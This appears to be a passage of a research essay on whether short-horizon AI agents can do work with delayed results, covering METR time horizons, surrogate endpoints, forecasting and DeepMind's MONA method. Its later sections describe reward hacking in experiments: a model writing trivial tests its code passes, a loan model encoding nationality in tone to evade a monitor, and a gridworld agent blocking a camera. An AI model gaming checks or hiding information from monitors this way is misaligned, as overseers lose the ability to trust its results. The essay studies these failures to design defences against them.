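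The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the earlier measurements were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and none of the tasks used took more than 30 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes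 to 5 hours.

It is less clear how much of the growth is transfer from short tasks. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score, and since agents work faster than people, a training episode of a few hours could cover a task that takes a person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers had focused their efforts. Some of the skill at long tasks may therefore come from practice at long tasks. Episodic agents could still gain skill this way, provided the whole task fits inside a safe episode.

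METR's measure covers some interdependence as well as length. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR's tasks do not involve delayed feedback, because METR designs them so that a program can score the work as soon as the agent stops. By this measure, planting a tree is a half-hour task, however long the tree takes to grow.

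### Compounding errors and recovery

An older reason to doubt that skill would carry over to long tasks is that small errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ is approximately

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

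| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80 per cent odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew an optimistic conclusion from this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

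They then checked whether the errors of real models are independent. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words with numbers. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. When the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With independent errors and a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

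Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and part from the models' own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was fully correct. They did worse when it contained errors, and making the models bigger did not help. The likely explanation is next-word training, which gives a model its knowledge of long work but can also lead it to repeat errors, since another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a text full of wrong sums.

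Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning before answering did not stop earlier wrong answers from lowering their accuracy. But models trained with reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. A separate test measured the largest number of additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every 9,800 additions. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do today.

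However, a model can ignore its past errors without repairing them. If it correctly adds the next number to a wrong total, the new total is still wrong. Sinha and colleagues did not give credit for self-correction, although they considered it a promising way to extend tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

An agent that can repair its own errors is much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent reliable at each step but notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, so the agent has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, compared with 69 without repairs. Its chance of completing a 500-step project rises from 0.7 to 61 per cent.

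An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers only partly stopped errors from leading to more errors. Programming provides plenty of outside information, because programs crash and tests fail. An investment strategy with a flaw that shows only in year five provides much less. The same agent might therefore catch nine errors in ten on a long programming task and almost none of the important ones on a slow project, even if it were equally careful at every step of both.

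Bad luck over many steps explains only some failures on long tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tested on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Many of the agent's failures must have come from lacking an ability that the task needed, which making fewer mistakes per step would not fix.

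### Work that is hard to score

Judgement seems to carry over less well. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it assessed their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. Its November 2026 report included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

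Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from a general index of capability, not direct measurements. Real tasks also depend on context that an outsider lacks, and METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor.

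So skill at checkable work carries over to work that needs judgement, but with a substantial loss. The loss is probably at least as large for work that is judged late, since that work usually lacks a reliable early test as well. But none of these studies measures the effect of delay. METR's researchers, for example, could assess a proposed evaluation as soon as they had read it, without waiting years to see whether it proved useful.

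### From long tasks to late results

Because skills can carry over from short tasks to long ones, the premise is much weaker than it first appeared. An agent without late rewards can still learn from people who had them, and it can apply general skills that it acquired on work with quick feedback. It cannot learn this way which new strategies work in the long run, but for very slow work, a long-horizon agent knows little about that either. A strictly episodic agent would also use its skills on slow projects only to earn reward before the cut-off, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that short-sighted training may not produce such short-sighted thinking.

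To test directly whether skill carries over to work with delayed feedback, researchers could give the same slow projects to systems with different time horizons and see whether the systems that handle longer tasks also get better results. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year project, so the systems tested would be far behind the newest ones by the end. Researchers could instead take old projects with known outcomes and ask a model to choose among the plans considered at the start. They would have to make sure the outcomes were not in the model's training data.

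## Early measurements and forecasts in place of late outcomes

An overseer, the person or system that sets the agent's reward, does not have to wait for a late result if something measurable within the episode predicts it. The overseer can reward the agent for this early proxy, which statisticians call a surrogate, and so give quick feedback on work whose results take ten years to appear. The argument against episodic agents assumes that no such proxy is good enough. Medical researchers have long relied on proxies because a trial that measures survival can take many years, while blood pressure or tumour size can change within weeks.

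### What a valid proxy needs

After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Their main comparison included only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. In 1991 the researchers reported that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had more than doubled the death rate, even though they improved the early measure. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

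Extra beats really did predict death, so a good proxy must do more than predict the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard. A measurement is a valid surrogate if testing whether the treatments affect it is also a valid way to test whether they affect the true outcome. Prentice turned this into two conditions that researchers can check against data. Let $x$ be the treatment, $S(t)$ the history of the proxy up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time $t$ among people who have not yet had it. The conditions are

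$$\lambda_T(t;\, S(t),\, x) = \lambda_T(t;\, S(t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_T(t;\, S(t)) \neq \lambda_T(t)$$

The equation on the left means that once a doctor knows a patient's proxy measurements, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the estimate of their risk. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the proxy. The inequality on the right means only that the proxy gives some information about risk. Extra heartbeats did, but the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by setting off more dangerous rhythms. If the drugs had affected survival only through the extra beats, the patients taking them would have died less often.

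Even a sensible proxy may not satisfy the equation. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer to judge screening programmes sooner than deaths would allow. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify, and that they are equivalent to the original definition only for yes-or-no outcomes.

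Prentice also stressed that a proxy is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good proxy for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. For an AI agent, the treatments are the actions it can take. If the agent finds new actions, evidence that a proxy worked for the actions people took in the past is therefore a weaker reason to trust it.

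### Combining several early measurements

A single early measurement rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment, but several together may come close. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a method for combining them that needs two datasets. The older one records people's background $X$, early measurements $S$ and late outcome $Y$. The newer one, from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes, records background, early measurements and who received the treatment.

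The researcher uses the older data to learn the average late outcome for people with given early measurements and background:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,\right]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the untreated group's average from the treated group's:

$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{\mu(S, X)}_{\text{treated}} - \overline{\mu(S, X)}_{\text{untreated}}$$

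The result equals the treatment's true average effect, apart from sampling error, if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Randomisation guarantees this. Surrogacy is Prentice's requirement that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements. Comparability means that people with the same background and early measurements have the same average late outcome in both datasets.

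Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped people on welfare in California find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of data. They used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments relate to employment over the full nine years.

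| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, and much of the early advantage later faded. Assuming after six quarters that the early effect would last would have overestimated the programme's value by more than 80 per cent. The surrogate index allowed for fading because it drew on nine years of data from elsewhere. Its standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the direct nine-year estimate, so six quarters of Riverside data gave an estimate at least as precise as nine years of data did.

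But in 1990 nobody could have known that six quarters would be enough. With only one quarter of data, the index would have missed most of the effect. Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions only because they had the late outcomes. Surrogacy looked plausible, since the treatment had almost no remaining link to late employment once they accounted for six quarters of early measurements. Comparability looked less plausible, because people in Riverside still differed by 1.1 points from people elsewhere with the same early results, more than chance would easily explain. The prediction was still accurate, but the data alone did not guarantee this. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

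Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of early measurements that have correctly predicted late results in several studies. This would help with future job programmes that resemble the old ones, though researchers would still have to wait nine years for the late results behind each entry.

### What changes when an agent tries to raise the proxy

An agent rewarded for a proxy has a reason to raise it by any available means, including ones that don't improve the late outcome. This differs from the Riverside programme, which nobody designed to score well on the surrogate index.

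Suppose that people who are employed after one year later have an average income of 30,000, while everyone else averages 18,000. If a programme raises employment from 50 to 60 per cent, the predicted gain per person is

$$0.10 \times (30{,}000 - 18{,}000) = 1{,}200$$

Now suppose that an agent reaches 60 per cent by putting the extra people in temporary jobs that lead to a later income of only 19,000. The true gain is

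$$0.10 \times (19{,}000 - 18{,}000) = 100$$

The proxy overstates the benefit by a factor of twelve. Surrogacy has failed because the people the agent placed in jobs later earn less than other employed people. A second programme that raised employment to only 56 per cent, but through ordinary jobs, would bring a true gain of 720. An agent that counts only employment after one year would still choose the temporary jobs.

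The overseer could add a second measurement, such as whether the job is permanent. Athey and colleagues make a similar suggestion about advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring the time they then spend on the seller's website should reduce the error. Some error would remain, because each added measurement blocks only the tricks that somebody has thought of. An agent rewarded for both clicks and time, for example, could look for confusing websites that take a long time to use.

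Optimising an imperfect proxy can be less harmful than this. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution, and a proxy that adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the plan with the highest proxy score would have a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best plan. Choosing by the proxy therefore captures roughly 70 per cent of the possible gain, although the chosen plan's score of about 4.6 is about twice its true value.

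This result depends on the proxy's errors being due to chance, with no plan in the set whose proxy score is far too high. That is a reasonable assumption when an agent chooses from a list that somebody else wrote without the proxy in mind, but a poor one when the agent writes the plans itself, because it can then search for cases like the temporary jobs, where the error is much larger than usual.

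### Proxies that companies optimise

Online platforms provide some of the best evidence on optimised proxies, because they run huge numbers of experiments and sometimes follow users long enough to see the late result. Spotify used to recommend the podcasts a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, replaced this with a score that multiplied the chance that a user would try a show by the number of days, out of the next 60, that they would be expected to listen to it if they did. In a randomised test, the new system increased listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81 per cent among users for whom the choice of system mattered. Fewer of these users tried the show, so the immediate measure would have favoured the old system.

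This system could learn about a new podcast only from people who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, shortened the wait by learning from incomplete listening histories. If a listener discovered a show ten days ago, the system has a record of which of those days they came back. It combines this record with patterns from older shows, whose 60-day histories are complete, to estimate how the new show will do, and it updates the estimate daily.

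Spotify tested this method on hundreds of millions of users over two months, against the version that waited for the full 60 days. Listening over 60 days per recommendation seen rose by more than 50 per cent for recently released shows, and by more than 10 per cent across all shows on the same part of the home page. Both figures measure the listening that followed, so the gain was not only in the proxy. Spotify now uses the method for podcast recommendations in several parts of its app.

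In simulations with Spotify's data, a system that looked only at whether users came back on the second day never learned to choose well, while one that used everything observed so far did almost as well as a hypothetical system that saw all 60 days of data immediately. The early signals were useful because Spotify already had many complete histories from older shows. When Zhang and colleagues removed what the method had learned from those shows, its advantage over simply waiting largely disappeared.

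*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result for 18-month revenue at a newspaper deciding which subscribers to offer discounts. Choosing subscribers by their revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice. A surrogate index built from several early measurements did better, and after the first month its estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months.

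These successes may be fairly typical of ordinary changes to an online service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They largely agreed that a change with a good short-run effect rarely has a bad long-run one, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy for the target than its short-run version. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time. But some effects keep growing. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and one year.

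The exceptions matter more for a capable agent than their rarity suggests. Facebook removed some of its limits on low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time fell by 0.5 per cent in the first three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

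Changes of this kind are rare among the thousands that engineers try, but an agent rewarded for one month of activity would have a reason to look for them, because clickbait effectively raises that activity. The Spotify and newspaper systems had less opportunity to do so, because Spotify's could only choose among podcasts that other people had made and the newspaper's could only choose who got a discount.

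### Forecasts

A forecast can stand in for a late outcome even when there are few finished cases of the same kind, because a forecaster can use anything they know. An overseer who rewards each step for its expected usefulness also relies on a forecast. How well this works depends partly on how accurate forecasts are over the relevant delay.

At short delays, the best AI systems seem to have caught up with skilled people. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute used its own benchmark to compare AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records, and judged that the best models were probably as good as those people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an automated forecaster run by the forecasting website Metaculus ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. It also ranked 33rd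 against the 54 forecasters who took part most, so the regulars were much tougher competition.

The main tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* restarts every four months, so its questions have to resolve quickly. In the spring 2026 season, all scored questions resolved between January and May. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Good results on such questions are strong evidence of forecasting skill over weeks or months, but much weaker evidence of skill over ten years.

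Forecasters in these tests can also use other forecasters' predictions. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's market questions, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price for whether a laboratory's unpublished research plan will succeed.

Evidence about forecasts over decades is scarce, partly because many old predictions are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using precise forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years.

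Their accuracy was surprisingly high. One measure is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation. Border changes were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 at five years, but no score fell below 0.75. Specialists had no clear advantage over generalists on borders.

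So people can forecast the answers to at least some questions 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. Somebody who knew in 1988 which countries had advanced nuclear programmes could already rank countries fairly well. A score based on ranking also does not show whether the probabilities were right, since halving them all would leave the score unchanged.

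An overseer usually needs a different kind of forecast, about which of two plans would work better. A diplomat can know which countries are likely to build a bomb without knowing which of two treaties would stop them. Such forecasts are also harder to check, since nobody can observe what the other treaty would have done. An agent whose reward depends on a forecast also has the same incentive as BoMAI to be convincing, whereas the people who wrote the Metaculus questions were not trying to inflate forecasts of Tesla's deliveries. A forecaster's record on ordinary questions therefore probably overstates how reliable they would be as the agent's overseer.

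### Which late outcomes have durable proxies

Early measurements work best for outcomes that repeat often, build up gradually and arrive within a year or two, such as regular listening or revenue from subscribers. The first days of listening are part of the 60-day total, so an agent that raises the proxy also raises at least some of the outcome. Many finished cases show how later listening usually follows from those first days. These proxies have remained useful when systems optimised them in real use, but those systems had a narrow choice of actions. The proxies also stand in for what the company measures, and 60 days of listening is not the same as a listener's long-term satisfaction.

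The length of the delay also affects how long a mistake can last. If an agent finds a way to inflate a proxy for a 60-day outcome, the company can see the disappointing results after two months and correct the reward. The agent can exploit the same flaw for nine years if the outcome takes that long to arrive, unless the company notices the exploit itself sooner.

Employment over several years is a less certain case. The Riverside test is good evidence that early measurements can evaluate a programme that people designed for other reasons, but little evidence that they would remain reliable if an agent designed programmes to score well on them. Medical proxies can be dependable for drugs that work in a familiar way, but they are much less so for drugs with new mechanisms, which are often the drugs researchers most want an agent to find.

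A new line of research or a company's one big strategic bet has few finished cases to learn from, and the most valuable plans may be those that least resemble earlier ones. Any early measurement will probably stop predicting the outcome of such work once plans are strongly optimised to score well on it. The premise that early judgements fail is therefore false for a lot of commercially important work, but probably true of measurements for the most novel work. For that work, the overseer has to rely on understanding why a plan should succeed.

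## Rewarding each step for its predicted value

An overseer who understands why a plan should succeed can reward its first step immediately, even if the result is years away. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, relies on such rewards. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Their main concern was multi-step hacks, because people may not realise what the early steps are for. The same method would also let an agent with a very short horizon do work whose value becomes clear only much later, if the overseer's forecasts are good enough.

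### From the whole return to a single step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s_i$ chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself, and the second is the expected reward from the rest of the episode. The second term gives the agent a reason to plan, including a reason to plan a hack. MONA removes it and adds the overseer's judgement instead:

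$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is for what the action achieves immediately, which is often nothing in the middle of a project. The approval reward $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing the action's results. To train a neural network this way, developers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval reward to each step's instantaneous reward, and treat every step as a complete episode.

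Suppose a research agent spends a morning cleaning a dataset. This produces no result, so $r^I$ is zero, but the overseer might give an approval of 0.6 because clean data will make the later analysis more reliable. Another agent spends the morning altering the program that will grade its final report. Ordinary training would eventually reward the alteration for the inflated grade it produces. Under MONA, the alteration earns only the approval the overseer gives it that morning. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, explained in *43* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that preparations for a hack usually look strange to people. The overseer only has to give these preparations less approval than honest work, and doesn't have to recognise the hack.

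Approval also solves most of the credit assignment problem, since each step gets its own score and nobody has to work out afterwards which of a thousand steps mattered. But the overseer has to do that work in advance, and Lindner thought collecting the approvals would probably cost more than the simpler training saved.

Between MONA and ordinary training lies a version in which the agent counts the rewards from the next $M$ steps. If $M = 1$ stands for MONA itself, the objective is roughly

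$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k\, r^I(s_{i+k}, a_{i+k}) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

Here $M$ is the optimisation horizon. A larger $M$ usually makes the agent more capable, but also lets it find longer hacks. Developers can make a similar trade-off by changing how much work counts as one step. Lindner advised Filan to choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not recover from. For instance, an overseer might judge an agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result, as in ordinary training.

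### What the incentive theorem shows

Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about MONA's incentives using a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. The objective includes all the later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. MONA's objective includes only the two rewards for the current step, so no path leads through a later situation to a reward in the objective.

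One of those two rewards is the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, just as Boxed Myopic AI has an incentive to convince its operator. The theorem does rule out an incentive to use today's action to get more approval tomorrow.

The theorem also concerns the training objective, but a trained network may have learned other aims. Even a perfect optimiser could carry out a long hack by luck, if the first step earned approval for an unrelated reason and left the agent close enough to the payoff to see it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they could not prove it would be rare.

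A longer horizon does not always lead to more reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again.

A theorem gives a firmer result about ability. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn from the resulting situation, then MONA earns at least as much of that reward as the expert. At every step, the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. It can therefore outperform the expert by repeatedly finding steps that the expert would rate highly but would not have thought of. However, the theorem assumes that these ratings are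 exactly right, and no expert knows exactly what a half-finished ten-year project is worth.

### Tests and loans

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates work in which people rely partly on the agent to tell them how well it has done.

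With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did much better on the thorough tests.

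Filan asked why MONA had not produced trivial tests too, since they were just as correct as good ones. Lindner said the scoring model probably scored more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although nobody had told it to. The researchers had not tried a scorer that rewarded only correctness. So MONA's success here seems to have depended on the overseer's own sense of what makes a good test, which human overseers probably have to some degree too. MONA also did nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. The researchers used a length penalty to discourage that.

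The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary, and earned +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. The researchers built the data so that whether income exceeded expenses predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicted it 100 per cent of the time. The right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Without using nationality, the best possible average reward was

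$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The model trained in the ordinary way did better than this while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants in a more doubtful tone, and to read that tone when making its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score fell sharply. MONA's model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

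The monitor mattered less than it seemed. In one run, the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The approval also did not have to guide the model towards a useful summary. Lindner said that the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and that the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He would have expected some loss of performance if the applications had been long and the summaries short. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon can remove a hack, but weak evidence that approval can replace the foresight lost with a short horizon.

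Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and a computer could score the result immediately. Farquhar and colleagues also built a longer task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner told Filan that the team had started with more complex tasks, but the agents of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work. He expected such experiments to be much easier by 2025.

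### The camera and the boxes

For longer sequences, the researchers used a game on a four-by-four grid, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The point for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts only 50, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will always find the trick worthwhile.

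The approval came from a second program that the researchers had trained to push in only one box. They rated each action by how much reward this program would earn if it took over after that action. Blocking the camera gained little approval, because the second program would never push in another box.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead learned the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from all of them. The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. Agents with very short horizons often failed to finish the task, while those with very long ones still blocked the camera. Horizons in between worked, and Lindner recalled this range as something like 5 to 15 steps in one case. Larger errors raised the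 lower end of the range, because the agent had to look further ahead to make up for inaccurate approval.

Making the camera harder to block extended the range upwards. But in a real project, developers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess a safe horizon.

Lindner was surprised by how little the errors hurt, but he considered random errors fairly harmless. An overseer with a consistent bias, such as always overrating ambitious plans, will reward the same mistake every time. Forecasts of long-term value seem likely to have consistent biases, because nobody gets enough results to correct them.

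Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to this game to test what happens when the overseer must also be learned. The original team's published data confirmed the contrast between the methods when both trained a neural network. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 per cent, while MONA's agent never blocked the camera and succeeded in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple statistical models, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The reward was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it succeeded in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

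This is weak evidence about learned approval in general. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that nearly always fails also has few chances to cheat. With longer training, it might have become competent or started blocking the camera.

### Where the approval comes from

In a further loan experiment, the approval did depend on outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent no longer had any reason to cooperate with its future self, but the hack still reappeared. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, so the copy's decisions depended on the applicant's nationality even though the summaries didn't state it.

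Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. They describe six possible sources of approval, ordered roughly from the safest to the one that allows the most capable agent.

| Source of approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | The agent can learn only steps that would help the overseer's own plan |
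| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The agent may learn to make weak steps sound useful |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack causes it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
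| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The overseer waits for the real result and passes the reward back | This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with all its hacks |

The main language-model experiments used the second source, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often judge a plan they could not have made or carried out. The frozen copy in the loan experiment is an example of the fourth source.

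The third source could suit slow work because a market or a team of specialists should forecast better than a single overseer. But the traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, predict a high reward and so raise the approval. Filan pointed out that an overseer is safe if they cannot foresee the high reward, or if they foresee it and understand that it comes from cheating. The danger comes from an overseer who can tell that a plan will score well but not why. Lindner thought a person who imagines the consequences step by step was unlikely to be in this position, but agreed that a prediction market could be.

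If results take ten years, even a long-horizon agent would have to learn mainly from forecasts or simulations, so a developer gives up less by staying near the top of the table. The developer then mostly chooses between an overseer's judgement and a simulator, which may not be much better if it models a new industry or an untested scientific theory.

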